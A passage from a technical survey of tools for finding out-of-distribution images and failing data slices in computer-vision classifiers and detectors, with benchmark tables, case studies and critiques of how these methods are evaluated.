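| House numbers: dark 3s on light, light 5s on dark | The same digits with light and dark reversed | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Handwritten digits | Images from a different character set | 0.991 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

Deep ensembles did no better than chance on the house numbers, probably because all five copies of the network had learned brightness instead of shape. Most of the improvement came from the wider range of descriptions, since the version with one regression per description did nearly as well as the full version. The first two data sets suit this approach particularly well because each contains a single obvious cue that some of the descriptions can ignore.

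With an AUROC of 0.81, the detector still gives the familiar image the higher score in about one in five pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images. But it was more accurate among the highest-scoring images, which an analyst looks at first. In the dog-and-cat test, 46 of its 50 top-scoring images were unfamiliar, compared with 34 for deep ensembles and about 25 for a random choice.

### Known unknowns and unknown unknowns

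Chen and colleagues divide OOD samples by the confidence of the classifier under study. **Known unknowns** are unfamiliar images on which the classifier has low confidence. A developer can find many of these without a special tool, by sorting the test images by predicted probability. **Unknown unknowns** are unfamiliar images that the classifier labels with high confidence, so sorting does not separate them from familiar images. OoDAnalyzer can give them high OOD scores because the scores come from the separate set of 30 classifiers.

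Images with low OOD scores also fall into two groups. Those with low confidence are boundary samples, which lie between two classes without being unfamiliar. Those with high confidence are what Chen and colleagues call reliable samples. That label depends on the ensemble having enough variety. If all 30 classifiers and the main classifier mistook a white dog for a cat, the image would count as reliable.

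### Comparing test images with training images

OoDAnalyzer offers two ways to compare a high-scoring image with the training data, because the score alone does not explain what is unusual about the image. The side-by-side mode shows the training and test sets in separate grids. It suits questions about a whole category, such as whether the test set contains kinds of dog that the training set lacks. The overlaid mode puts both sets in one grid, with circles for training images and squares for test images. The user can then look at the training images nearest a suspicious one for clues to why the classifier got it wrong, such as white cats around a white dog.

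When the user zooms in, the system samples images as it does for the overview, favouring suspicious ones. Suppose the grid has nine cells and the user selects an area with four visible images and six hidden ones. The system keeps the four visible images, which helps the user stay oriented, and fills the other five cells with hidden ones. A tree beside the grid records each zoom so that the user can go back.

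### Four gaps in an animal classifier

In the first case study, a machine learning expert examined a classifier for wolves, tigers, rabbits, dogs and cats. The training set had 6,327 images and the test set had 12,282. The expert raised the colour scale's cutoffs until only the highest OOD scores stood out, found four suspicious regions in the grid, and investigated each one. The team then added images to the training set in four steps.

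| Suspicious test images | Suspected cause | Images added | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 79.56% |
| White dogs and black cats, mistaken for each other | Too little variety in coat colour | 48 light dogs, 44 dark cats | 84.01% |
| Cartoon cats and dogs, labelled as rabbits | No similar cartoons in the training data | 51 cartoons | 85.58% |
| Huskies, labelled as wolves | Very few huskies | 400 huskies | 88.23% |
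| Tabby cats, labelled as tigers | Few cats with striped coats | 400 tabby cats | 89.12% |

The cartoons are an example of how the views work together. Saliency maps highlighted the characters' ears. In the overlaid grid, the expert found many rabbits with prominent ears among the nearby training images, but no cartoons. Cartoonists exaggerate ears, and the classifier had probably learned to associate large ears with rabbits.

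Chen and colleagues then enlarged the test set and included 1,000 images of leopards, a class missing from the training data. Accuracy fell from 89.12% to 84.21%. A second expert found two regions with high OOD scores and saw leopards among the tigers. After the team added 400 leopard images to the training data, accuracy rose to 89.71%.

The leopards account for nearly all the drop in accuracy. A model with no leopard class misclassifies every leopard, and leopards made up 1,000 of the 19,413 test images. If accuracy on the other animals had stayed at 89.12%, overall accuracy would have been 84.5%.

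### Missing and mislabelled retinal scans

The second case study involved two eye doctors and a model for detecting retinal oedema, a swelling caused by fluid, in cross-sectional scans. The model was trained on 8,960 scans and classified 90.47% of the 1,920 test scans correctly.

One doctor zoomed in on a suspicious group of scans that looked healthy at first glance. They contained small cavities, a sign of oedema, but the retina was not obviously thickened. None of the nearest training scans had this combination, and saliency maps suggested that the model was not using the cavities. The doctor collected 57 similar scans, which the team expanded to 640 by making altered copies. Accuracy rose to 93.02%.

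The other doctor examined scans with small bright spots, which can support a diagnosis of oedema. The model detected obvious spots but missed faint ones, and nearby training scans showed only obvious ones. The team added 512 images made from 63 scans with faint spots, and accuracy reached 94.53%. Over the two steps, errors fell from 183 to 105.

A third group also had high OOD scores, but its misclassified scans had no visible feature in common. The doctor checked the 16 nearest training images and found that three had the wrong label, then found more mislabeled images in a wider search of the same area. The doctor concluded that these test scans were not OOD. Contradictory labels on similar images can make the models in the ensemble disagree, which raises the entropy just as unfamiliar images do. Collecting more scans of this kind would have wasted effort and left the wrong labels in place.

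### Whether the diagnoses explain the gains

The rise in accuracy is Chen and colleagues' main evidence that users found the right causes, but they report no control in which they added the same number of random images. More training data often improves accuracy whichever images are added, so part of the gain might have occurred even if users had diagnosed nothing.

This objection is much stronger for some steps than others. The first 92 animal images enlarged the training set by only 1.5%, yet the model then classified about 550 more test images correctly. Adding 92 random cats and dogs would be unlikely to do that. But the 400 huskies increased the number of dogs by almost a third, and 400 dogs of mixed breeds might also have helped the model separate dogs from wolves. The 400 tabby cats raised accuracy by less than one percentage point.

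The team also chose the new images after inspecting the same test set on which they measured the improvement. The results show that the new images filled gaps in that test set, but the gain could be smaller on images the team had not inspected. A better experiment would split the test images in two, let users inspect one half, and measure accuracy on the other. It would compare three ways of choosing the same number of new images: at random, by OOD score alone, and with the full display. The difference in accuracy between the last two would measure what the display contributes.

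The participants also differed from typical users because they were collaborators who had helped define the tool's requirements, and the researchers operated the system for them. The expert who found the colour problem in the case study had already described a similar one in the early interviews. The other findings are better evidence that the tool helps people discover new problems, especially the wrong labels, which nobody had been looking for.

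### Automatic detectors in 2025 and 2026

A better score could reduce the need for a display, and researchers have proposed dozens of new scores since 2020. Benchmarks usually separate far-OOD images, which have little in common with the training classes, from near-OOD images, which resemble them. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested 18 detectors on classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on three kinds of medical image. The table compares the simplest detector, which uses the classifier's highest class probability, with the best result in each column.

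| Training images | Highest probability, near-OOD | Highest probability, far-OOD | Best detector, near-OOD | Best detector, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with a vision transformer | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet, with a CNN (ResNet-50) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Cells in tumour tissue | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Gallbladder surgery | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Brain scans | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

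On photographs, detectors now handle far-out-of-distribution (far-OOD) images well but are still weak on near-OOD ones. Shin and Kim explain that a far-OOD image mostly fails to activate the features typical of its predicted class, whereas a near-OOD image activates them much as a real member of the class would. For example, a husky would be a near-OOD image for a classifier trained on wolves but not huskies.

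The proposed remedy uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each class, the method picks the 16 features that are most active on its training images, then measures how unusual a new image is along those 16 directions, allowing for how much the class normally varies in each. Adding this measure to an existing score improved near-OOD detection in all 126 combinations of detector and network, but the strongest detectors gained only a point or two. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, even the best combination on the three main networks accepted about 61% of the near-OOD images.

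The medical results look better, and the near-perfect scores come from a detector that uses a network's early layers, where a change of scanner or stain is easy to detect. Gutbrod and colleagues found that it did much worse on tumour cells of a new type from the same scanner and hospital. A hospital could use it to detect new equipment but could not rely on it to detect a new disease. The next-best method averaged 0.81 on near-OOD images.

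Confidence was nearly useless for detecting the medical near-OOD images and sometimes misleading. In *OpenMIBOOD*, one model that identified surgical instruments had an average confidence of 79% when it labelled familiar images "grasper", but its average confidence in the same label was 94% on images of unfamiliar robotic instruments. Sorting images from least to most confident would put these unknown unknowns at the bottom of the list. Detector rankings on natural photographs also did not hold for medical images.

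The best detector also depends on how the classifier was trained. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) applied 21 detectors to 56 networks that shared one architecture and one training set but differed in training method. Detection improved with classification accuracy up to the accuracy of the standard network, then declined slightly, and no detector was best for every network. A developer who retrains a classifier to make it more accurate should therefore test the detector again.

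Some of the benchmark figures are unreliable. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) describes supposedly unfamiliar test images that contain familiar classes, such as aeroplanes in pictures of the sky. To obtain cleaner data, the researchers photographed 3.1 million objects on an industrial sorting machine. They tested 22 detectors and concluded that even far-OOD detection remains unsolved. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a more extreme error in a document benchmark. The "unfamiliar" class had been part of the training data, which produced an AUROC of 0.326, well below chance. The AUROC was 0.911 when the class was properly held out. An audit of 24 standard benchmark pairs found no sign that this mistake is widespread.

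### Asking people about a few cases

Some recent methods ask people for feedback while the system is running. *CHILD* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) processes medical images one at a time and asks a doctor to review at most 5% of them. It selects images whose scores lie just on the familiar side of the estimated boundary, because accepting an unfamiliar disease as familiar is more dangerous than the reverse. It stores the feature vectors of the reviewed images and adjusts later scores by comparing new images with them.

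Suppose a new image has a similarity of 0.7 to the nearest image that doctors confirmed as familiar and 0.9 to the nearest one they confirmed as unfamiliar. The program subtracts the second number from the first, which gives −0.2. Because the larger similarity exceeds 0.8, it also adds −1, for a total of −1.2. It multiplies this total by 0.08, which lowers the image's familiarity score by 0.096.

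Across four medical data sets, this raised the average AUROC from 0.755 to 0.819. Ye and colleagues also tested choosing the images for review at random while using the feedback in the same way, a kind of control that OoDAnalyzer's case studies lack. This gave an AUROC of 0.814, so most of the benefit came from having some confirmed examples, and careful selection added little. The experiment used the data sets' own labels in place of doctors' feedback, so it did not include human mistakes or delays.

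*ASAT* (2025) uses expert labels to update both the score and the threshold while controlling the false positive rate. It too relies on the experts' labels being correct, and its guarantee on that rate holds only while the mix of incoming images stays stable. Neither method helps the expert work out why an image is unfamiliar, since the expert only supplies a label and the program makes the updates.

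### Naming unfamiliar objects with OW-CLIP

OW-CLIP combines a visual display with the next step, teaching the model a new class. Duan, Xue and colleagues (2025) designed it for object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture and name them.

When a box matches none of the known classes well enough, the system marks its contents as unknown. It groups the unknown objects by their CLIP feature vectors and displays them on a t-SNE map. The user can draw a loop around a cluster to see its images, or click on one object to retrieve the 100 most similar ones, which helps where the map mixes several classes.

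The user types a name, such as "zebra", and a language model generates ten phrases describing the animal's appearance. The user then ticks the accurate ones. The system also suggests training images, sorted by whether they show a complete object or only part of one. In one example, the user kept three of the ten phrases and 123 of the 128 suggested images of complete zebras.

CLIP sometimes matches part of an object to a label more strongly than the whole object. Training then uses cropped copies to counter this. If a crop keeps half of a complete zebra, the training target gives "zebra" a probability of 0.5 and divides the rest equally among the other classes. With 21 classes, each of the other 20 gets 0.025.

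Duan and colleagues added 20 classes to a detector already trained on 20. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for how accurately the detector finds and names objects.

| Method | Annotations for the new classes | Score on all 40 classes |
|---|---|---|
| RandBox, the strongest existing method | 113,741 | 45.2 |
| RandBox with less data | 5,528 | 33.7 |
| OW-CLIP | 4,391 | 40.0 |
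| OW-CLIP with less data | 1,033 | 37.3 |

Human choices account for part of this result. Without manual selection of phrases, the score fell from 40.0 to 38.3, and without the division into complete and partial objects, it fell to 36.8. But the experiment started from a fixed list of 20 classes, so it tested how well people can prepare training data and not whether they notice classes they weren't told to expect. In a separate study, 20 first-time users took an average of 3.6 minutes per class, but the study didn't compare the tool with any other.

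OW-CLIP has a limitation similar to OoDAnalyzer's. It never labels an unfamiliar object "unknown" if the object closely matches a known class, so the object never appears on the map. The phrases can also introduce new shortcuts. Duan and colleagues report that choosing two phrases about a zebra's stripes can lead the model to rely on stripes and mislabel other striped things, much as the animal classifier mistook tabby cats for tigers.

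### Explaining an image by the objects in it

In *Visual Concept Networks*, Ganguly, Gupta and Chaudhary (2024) try to build the explanation into the detector. An object-detection model lists the objects in a picture, such as chairs, tables and lamps. The program turns the list into a graph, with a node for each kind of object and lines between those that appear together. It then condenses the graph into a vector for an OOD detector. To explain a result, the program finds the most similar graph from the familiar images and compares the two. An analyst might learn, for example, that a picture has pews where the nearest familiar scene has dining chairs.

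This works when scenes contain different things. In a test that separated outdoor views of churches from dining rooms, AUROC was about 0.9. For living rooms and dining rooms, which share much of their furniture, most versions scored between 0.54 and 0.60, and the best reached 0.70. These versions had also trained on examples of the "unfamiliar" scenes. Without them, every version was close to chance on this near-OOD task. Ganguly and colleagues report no test of whether the explanations help people. The explanations can include only objects that the object-detection model recognises.

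### What the display adds to a better score

The remedy for an image with a high out-of-distribution score depends on why it scored highly. In OoDAnalyzer's case studies, similar scores led to four actions: adding more varied examples of an existing class, adding a new class, collecting scans with a rare combination of signs, and correcting labels. Users chose between these by comparing the high-scoring images with neighbouring training images. A more accurate detector would have given them a better starting list, but they would still have needed to make that comparison.

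The display can also reveal some images that the score misses. A person who sees a white dog among white cats can recognise the mistake even if all 30 classifiers agree on "cat". However, OoDAnalyzer uses the score to decide which images to emphasise and, in large collections, which to draw, so the images that the score misses are the least likely to appear.

Developers can also review a random sample of the low-scoring images to estimate how many unfamiliar images the detector misses, which the list of top scores cannot show. If six of 200 sampled images are unfamiliar, a set of 10,000 low-scoring images probably contains around 300, though an estimate from such a small sample is rough.

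## Finding groups of images on which a model fails

An OOD score marks individual images that look unlike the training data. A model can also fail on a group of images that look ordinary, and if the group is small, these failures barely lower the model's overall accuracy. Slice discovery is the search for such groups. A typical method sorts a data set into groups of similar images, measures the model's accuracy on each, and shows the worst groups with some indication of what the images in each have in common.

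### How an average hides a failing slice

Suppose a developer tests an animal classifier on 10,000 photographs, 500 of them taken at night.

| Photographs | Number | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at night | 500 | 250 | 50% |
| All others | 9,500 | 250 | 97.4% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

The night photographs make up 5% of the test set but account for half the errors. If the classifier misclassified every night photograph, its overall accuracy would still be 92.5%.

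Real models can be just as uneven. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) lists an average accuracy of 94.9% and a worst-group accuracy of 47.7% for ordinary training on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity face photographs.

If every photograph had a label for the time of day, it would be trivial to find the group of night photographs. CelebA records 40 yes-or-no attributes for each face, such as blond hair or a smile. But there are 780 pairs of attributes, and each pair defines four groups, which gives 3,120 groups, many of them tiny. Most image collections have far fewer labels and may lack the one that matters. For example, *VibE* points out that a data set with demographic labels may not record tattoos or head coverings.

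Some earlier tools let people browse groups of images found by a clustering program. DendroMap arranges similar images in nested rectangles, so a user can zoom from broad groups to narrow ones. VISCUIT, from 2022, concentrates on biased groups. It lists the groups found by an algorithm called UDIS and lets users inspect the neurons that respond to them (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, *VISLIX*, 2025). Newer systems do more to help users work out what the images in a group have in common.

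### Clustering by what the model relied on

A model can fail on images with similar content for different reasons. A classifier may rely on the duck in one picture of a duck on a lake and on the water in another. *AttributionScanner* (Xuan, Ono and colleagues, 2024) separates the two cases by including saliency when it clusters the images. It takes a trained CNN and a set of labelled images, and needs no further information about what the images show.

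1. **Weight the features.** The last convolutional layer produces a list of activations Fᵢⱼ for each position in the image. The program computes a Grad-CAM map and scales it so that its values Wᵢⱼ add up to 1. It then takes the weighted average F_W = Σ Fᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ.
2. **Project the results.** UMAP reduces the weighted vectors to two dimensions.
3. **Cluster the points.** K-means assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. The program raises k until the images in each slice have similar weighted vectors, with an average cosine similarity of 0.8 to the slice's mean.

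Suppose an image has four positions and the layer has two filters, one for birds and one for water. The bird occupies one position, with activations (4, 0), and water fills the other three, with activations (0, 4). A plain average is (1, 3) whatever the model relied on. If the saliency map puts a weight of 0.7 on the bird and 0.1 on each patch of water, the weighted average is (2.8, 1.2). If the weights are 0.1 on the bird and 0.3 on each patch of water, it is (0.4, 3.6). The same image would therefore appear in different places on the map of images for two models that relied on different parts of it.

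K-means runs on the two-dimensional UMAP projection, so distortions in the projection can affect the borders between slices. The similarity check uses the full vectors, so it partly guards against this. Any fault in the Grad-CAM maps also carries over into the slices.

The main display, the Attribution Mosaic, gives each slice a tile in the shape of its region on the map. To fill a tile, the program starts with the average of the slice's images and adjusts the pixels until the network's activations approach the slice's mean vector. A tile might show strands of grey hair, or only colour with no recognisable object. These synthetic images can mislead, so selecting a tile also shows the slice's real images and their heat maps. The colour of a tile's border can show the slice's accuracy, and an alternative layout separates correct predictions from each type of error.

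Users double-click a tile to mark its slice as resting on a core feature, which is part of what the label means, or on a spurious one. The program spreads these marks to nearby images on the map and gives every slice a spuriousness score from 0 to 1. Roughly, if an unmarked image has four equally close neighbours, three scoring 1 and one scoring 0, its own score moves towards 0.75. This method assumes that spurious slices lie close together and far from core ones. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when a classifier has many classes, since two distant slices may both rest on core features.

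### What users found with AttributionScanner

In the first case study, machine learning experts examined a CelebA classifier that recognised grey hair with 98.03% accuracy. They marked two slices in which the network clearly relied on the hair. They then used the spuriousness scores to find other slices, including some with high accuracy where the network relied on the mouth or eyes. On one slice, the network used the background and its accuracy was only 72.41%. The experts also found a group of mislabelled faces.

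The second case study used Waterbirds, a benchmark whose creators cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. The experts sorted the slices by accuracy and found that the network relied on water in the worst one. In another slice, it relied on land backgrounds and mistook many waterbirds for landbirds. But it relied on the bird in a slice where the birds all looked alike, perhaps because this made them as easy to learn as the background.

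The experts in the Waterbirds study already knew about the background bias and worked as if they did not, so the study shows that the display can make a known bias visible. The mislabelled faces and the reliance on mouths are better evidence that the display can reveal something unexpected.

Xuan and colleagues then tried to correct both models. They added random noise to the regions that the saliency maps highlighted in images from the spurious slices, and retrained the models. To test the result, they measured accuracy with noise over the spurious regions and then over the core regions.

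| Model | Waterbirds accuracy | With noise over spurious regions | With noise over core regions | Grey hair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.74% | 82.99% | 82.83% | 98.03% |
| Retrained using the experts' marks | 89.57% | 86.41% | 79.82% | 98.03% |
| Retrained using the spread marks | 90.41% | 87.41% | 77.90% | 98.08% |

The original bird model lost about the same amount of accuracy whether the noise was over the bird or the background. After retraining, noise over the bird reduced accuracy much more than noise over the background, which suggests that the model now relied more on the bird. However, the test favours the retrained model, because it had been trained on the same kind of noise in the same kind of region. Xuan and colleagues also do not report worst-group accuracy, so we cannot tell from the rise from 85.74% to 90.41% how the model performs on waterbirds over land.

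### Describing a detector's errors in words

VISLIX builds slices from individual detections rather than whole images, because an object detector can correctly detect five cars in a street scene and miss a sixth. It counts a detection as correct if the detection's overlap with the true box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover, exceeds 0.5. For example, two boxes of 100 square pixels that share 60 cover 140 in total, which gives 0.43, so the detection counts as wrong.

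For each false detection or missed object, the system crops out the bounding box and a region twice its size. BLIP-2, a vision-language model, turns the crops into feature vectors. A clustering program then looks for dense groups of errors and leaves out isolated ones.

Next, the system writes an explanation of each error. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, reports what is in the crop, the weather and lighting, and whether anything blocks the object. GPT-3.5 uses the answers to generate up to ten follow-up questions and suggests a cause. It then summarises the most typical explanations in each slice.

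Yan and colleagues asked six experts in driver assistance to examine detectors for cars, people, dogs and chairs. VISLIX produced 13 slices for the car detector. One contained mistakes at airports, and another involved motorcycles and had a precision (the share of detections that were correct) of 0.12.

Experts could also propose slices. One suspected that snow caused errors and typed "Car in the snow weather". The system found five false detections and eight missed cars whose explanations matched the phrase. It reported a precision of 0.38 and a recall, the share of real cars detected, of 0.27. Those figures imply three correct detections, so the slice contains only 16 cases.

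The way VISLIX counts correct detections also makes such a slice hard to judge. It generates explanations only for errors, so a text search cannot find cars that the detector recognised in snow. Instead, the system adds correct detections whose feature vectors lie close to those of the errors. It would miss correct detections in snowy scenes that look somewhat different, even if there were many. A low score for a proposed slice is therefore a reason to look further, but it does not measure how well the detector performs in snow.

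Three of the experts examined the person detector and saved eight slices. Yan and colleagues retrieved similar pictures from the training set and trained the detector on them for one more pass. Mean average precision rose from 0.754 to 0.788. One more pass on the original training data lowered it to 0.727, so extra training alone does not explain the gain. But this drop also shows that a single pass can shift the score by 2.7 points, not much less than the 3.4-point gain.

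The explanations were sometimes wrong. One slice contained dogs partly hidden by towels or pillows, but according to the summary, the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Most of the individual explanations were sound, and GPT-3.5 seems to have introduced the error when it combined them. The system also misread very small detections, and a written hint about their size did not help. Users can edit a summary if they notice that it is wrong.

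### Comparing a subgroup with the rest of the data

VibE, from Apple, focuses on testing suspected causes of failure. Its developers interviewed seven engineers and found that the engineers seldom tested their theories before changing the model or requesting more data. One had found that all the low-scoring burger images in a food detector's test set also contained other dishes, such as fries or bread, but could not tell which, if any, caused the low scores. Another spent one to two hours picking out faces with a particular feature by hand.

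VibE clusters images into subgroups by their CLIP feature vectors. It needs only the model's results, not its internal activations, so it works with any vision model. A vision-language model captions every image, and GPT-4 uses the captions to summarise each subgroup. To suggest causes of failure, GPT-4 compares the captions of the ten images in a subgroup on which the model performs worst with those of the ten on which it performs best, and proposes ten concepts that are more common among the worst.

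The program ranks these suggestions by AUROC, which measures how well each concept's CLIP similarity separates the worst images from the best. It computes AUROC on the same images that prompted the suggestions, and there are so few of them that some concepts will score well by luck. Among ten concepts unrelated to each other or to the errors, the best would typically score about 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. The ranking can help decide what to check first, but it cannot confirm what caused the errors.

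To confirm a finding, the user can search the whole data set by text. The engineer in the burger example could retrieve burgers with fries and burgers with bread, then compare the model's scores on the two groups. Unlike the search in VISLIX, this one covers successes as well as failures. The results depend on CLIP, which may return some burgers without fries when the user searches for burgers with fries.

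VibE also shows a 95% confidence interval for each subgroup's mean score. It computes the interval by drawing many random samples from the subgroup, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the mean varies. For a subgroup with 50% accuracy, the interval runs from roughly 28% to 72% if there are 20 images, and from about 46% to 54% if there are 500.

An interval for one slice's accuracy does not account for the number of slices the user has looked through. Suppose a model is 95% accurate and its mistakes are random. If a program divides 1,000 images into 50 slices of 20, about four of the slices will have an accuracy of 85% or less by chance. A user who starts with the worst slice is likely to find one of these, and a language model can usually generate a description of something the images in it share. Checking the suspected cause on new images guards against mistaking such a slice for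 a real weakness.

### Naming slices without a display

Two methods from 2026 name slices automatically. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object to explanations written by a separate language model, because that model has no access to how the classifier reached its answer. They instead use a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first estimates the probability of each concept on a fixed list, such as "medium size", and then predicts the class from those estimates alone.

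CB-SLICE begins with the misclassified images and looks for the concepts that affect the result most. For each concept, it computes

T = (1 − c) D(y₀ ‖ y) + c D(y₁ ‖ y)

where c is the estimated probability that the concept is present and y is the original set of class probabilities. The program obtains y₀ by setting the concept to absent and y₁ by setting it to present. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. After choosing the most influential concepts for each class, the program clusters the errors by their concept scores. It favours clusters whose images share both the same true concepts and the same predicted ones. Finally, it names each slice after the concepts that would do most to change which slice an image belongs to.

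In one Waterbirds slice, the model wrongly estimated that some landbirds were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds, so this mistake pushed the model towards predicting "waterbird". The model classified roughly 80% of landbirds on water correctly, so the water background alone could not explain these errors.

The method can also distinguish errors caused by misidentifying a concept from errors caused by a rare combination of concepts. In a CelebA test of predicting a person's sex, one slice contained men with blond hair and no big nose. The model had identified these attributes correctly, but the combination was rare among men, and the final step had learned little about it. Adding more photographs of such men would be a sensible remedy. When the model misidentifies a concept, the developer instead needs examples that make the concept easier to recognise.

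CB-SLICE depends heavily on its labels. For Waterbirds, it uses 112 annotated properties of the birds plus the background. Someone with those labels could find the background bias by calculating accuracy for each combination of bird and background. CB-SLICE is useful for sorting through many combinations, but it cannot name a cause that is missing from its labels.

UNBOX requires only the classifier's output probabilities. A language model writes a description, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier scores the picture for the chosen class. One language-model agent then suggests how to improve the description, another rewrites it, and the process repeats for up to 1,000 rounds. Each round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end graphics processors, so the longest searches take around four hours per class.

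The search for biases in Waterbirds starts from "a picture of a bird". Whenever a generated picture gets a high score, LLaVA lists five of its visual features, and the program counts how often each feature recurs. "Branch" recurred for landbirds and "water" for waterbirds.

Carnemolla and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 88.6% on Waterbirds, but that figure comes from a further step that does need training images. They used CLIP and the discovered words to sort the training set into groups, then trained a classifier with distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which gives more weight to groups with high error. GEORGE, an older method, clusters a flat projection of the network's features within each class to form its groups.

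| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.3% | 62.6% | 94.9% | 47.7% |
| GEORGE | 95.7% | 76.2% | 94.6% | 54.9% |
| DRO with groups from UNBOX | 91.0% | 88.6% | 90.9% | 90.0% |
| DRO with the true groups | 91.5% | 89.9% | 93.3% | 90.0% |

The words found by UNBOX were almost as useful for correcting the bias as the true group labels. An outside auditor with access only to a company's prediction service could find these words but could not use them to correct the bias. The words also do not show how often the classifier fails on real photographs, since the search uses only generated images. UNBOX also works poorly on features that are hard to put into words. For example, it failed on howler monkeys, where the classifier seems to respond to subtle textures in the foliage.

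### Scoring methods on planted slices

Waterbirds and CelebA are popular for these tests because researchers know in advance which groups models are likely to fail on. In Waterbirds, these are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy after retraining scores a slice discovery method only indirectly, because it also depends on the retraining. Konforti and colleagues use two measures to compare the discovered slices directly with the planted ones.

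**Precision@10** pairs each planted slice with the discovered slice that matches it best. It is the fraction of the ten most typical images in the discovered slice that belong to the planted slice, averaged over all planted slices. If eight of the ten images are correct for landbirds on water and six are correct for waterbirds on land, the score is 0.7.

**Matched group frequency** is the fraction of all images in a matched slice that belong to the planted slice. If 50 of the 200 images do, the frequency is 0.25, even if the ten most typical images all belong to the planted slice.

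The results below are for the same kind of concept bottleneck model. Domino groups images using CLIP, and HiBug2 checks combinations of automatically generated attributes.

| Method | Waterbirds, Precision@10 | Waterbirds, matched frequency | CelebA, Precision@10 | CelebA, matched frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| GEORGE | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| HiBug2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
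| Domino | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| CB-SLICE | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Part of CB-SLICE's lead probably comes from clustering only the errors. If 50 of 1,000 images belong to planted slices, and the model gets 20 of those 50 and 10 of the other 950 wrong, the planted slices make up 5% of all images but 67% of the errors. Even a random selection of errors would score well. Konforti and colleagues suggest that leaving out correctly classified images helps their method.

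Neither measure depends on how much of a planted group the method found. A slice of ten landbirds on water would get a perfect score on both, even if the method missed hundreds of others. Konforti and colleagues defend preferring small, uniform slices because they can reveal separate causes within a broad group. That is reasonable for diagnosis, but a developer who wants to know how many people or images a fault affects also needs the size of the group.

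Interactive tools are harder to score because the result depends on the user. Yan and colleagues adapted VISLIX to Waterbirds and found five problematic slices with it, compared with seven using AttributionScanner. The AttributionScanner slices mostly reflected backgrounds, while the VISLIX slices also involved particular species, scenes and labelling mistakes. A score based only on the planted backgrounds would not count any mislabelled birds that a user found.

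Average accuracies are also hard to compare across papers. The ordinary Waterbirds model averages 97.3% in Carnemolla and colleagues' table and 85.74% in the AttributionScanner study. One likely reason is that the averages weight the rare groups differently. If a model correctly classifies 99% of images in the common groups and 65% in the rare ones, its average is 97.3% when the rare groups make up 5% of the images and 82% when they make up half.

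### When clusters follow the wrong feature

The main technical objection to clustering is that it groups images by whatever varies most, which may be unrelated to the errors. Suppose two features describe each face photograph. Background brightness is either 0 or 10, and the feature that causes the errors is either 0 or 2, with all four combinations equally common. K-means is designed to minimise the squared distance from each point to the centre of its cluster. With two clusters, a split by brightness leaves an average squared distance of 1, and a split by the other feature leaves 25. K-means therefore separates bright backgrounds from dark ones, and both clusters have the same error rate.

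With four clusters, each combination gets its own cluster, and the failing group appears. AttributionScanner uses 46 to 50 slices, which helps for the same reason, although more slices take more work to inspect and each contains fewer images. Saliency weighting also helps by reducing the influence of backgrounds that the model does not use. Clustering only the errors removes much of the variation among images that the model handles well.

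K-means and GEORGE scored poorly on planted slices, which fits this explanation. On CelebA, training with GEORGE's clusters raised worst-group accuracy by only about seven points, compared with 42 points for training with the true groups.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives clustering a harder test. It uses SpRAy, which computes a saliency map for each image, links similar maps in a graph, and clusters the result. SpRAy works well in simple cases. For example, when half the images of the digit 0 are red, it produces one cluster where the network relied on colour and another where it relied on shape.

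Delzer and Bender trained classifiers on nine versions of five data sets, including faces, tissue slides and ovarian follicles. Most versions had only 1,000 images, with an extremely strong spurious correlation. Each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. One tissue classifier scored 99% on the validation set because it had learned to recognise the colour cast of each hospital's slides. On a balanced test set, its accuracy averaged 55.3% across the groups and was 9.2% on the worst group.

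SpRAy produced usable group labels for only five of the nine versions. It failed on both versions of a hair-colour task, where the spurious feature was the person's gender, and on one of the two tissue versions. Gender depends on many small visual cues, so the saliency maps did not fall into clear groups. The small number of rare images probably also contributed, since eight images can easily be absorbed into a larger cluster.

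Some of the successful clusterings took extensive adjustment, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the spurious feature could repeat them. Poor labels can also reduce accuracy. On the follicle images, one correction method raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with the true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels.

An interactive display does not necessarily solve this problem. Delzer and Bender also inspected the clusters on t-SNE and UMAP maps and could label them by hand, but they still failed on four versions. They could at least tell from the maps which labels were too poor to use.

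A display is more helpful when users can form groups that the clustering missed. In the VISLIX study, an expert noticed a dense patch of errors that the program had not reported as a slice. The expert drew a box around it and found people with horses, a group on which the detector's precision was 0.32. The expert could find this group because the errors were already close together on the map.

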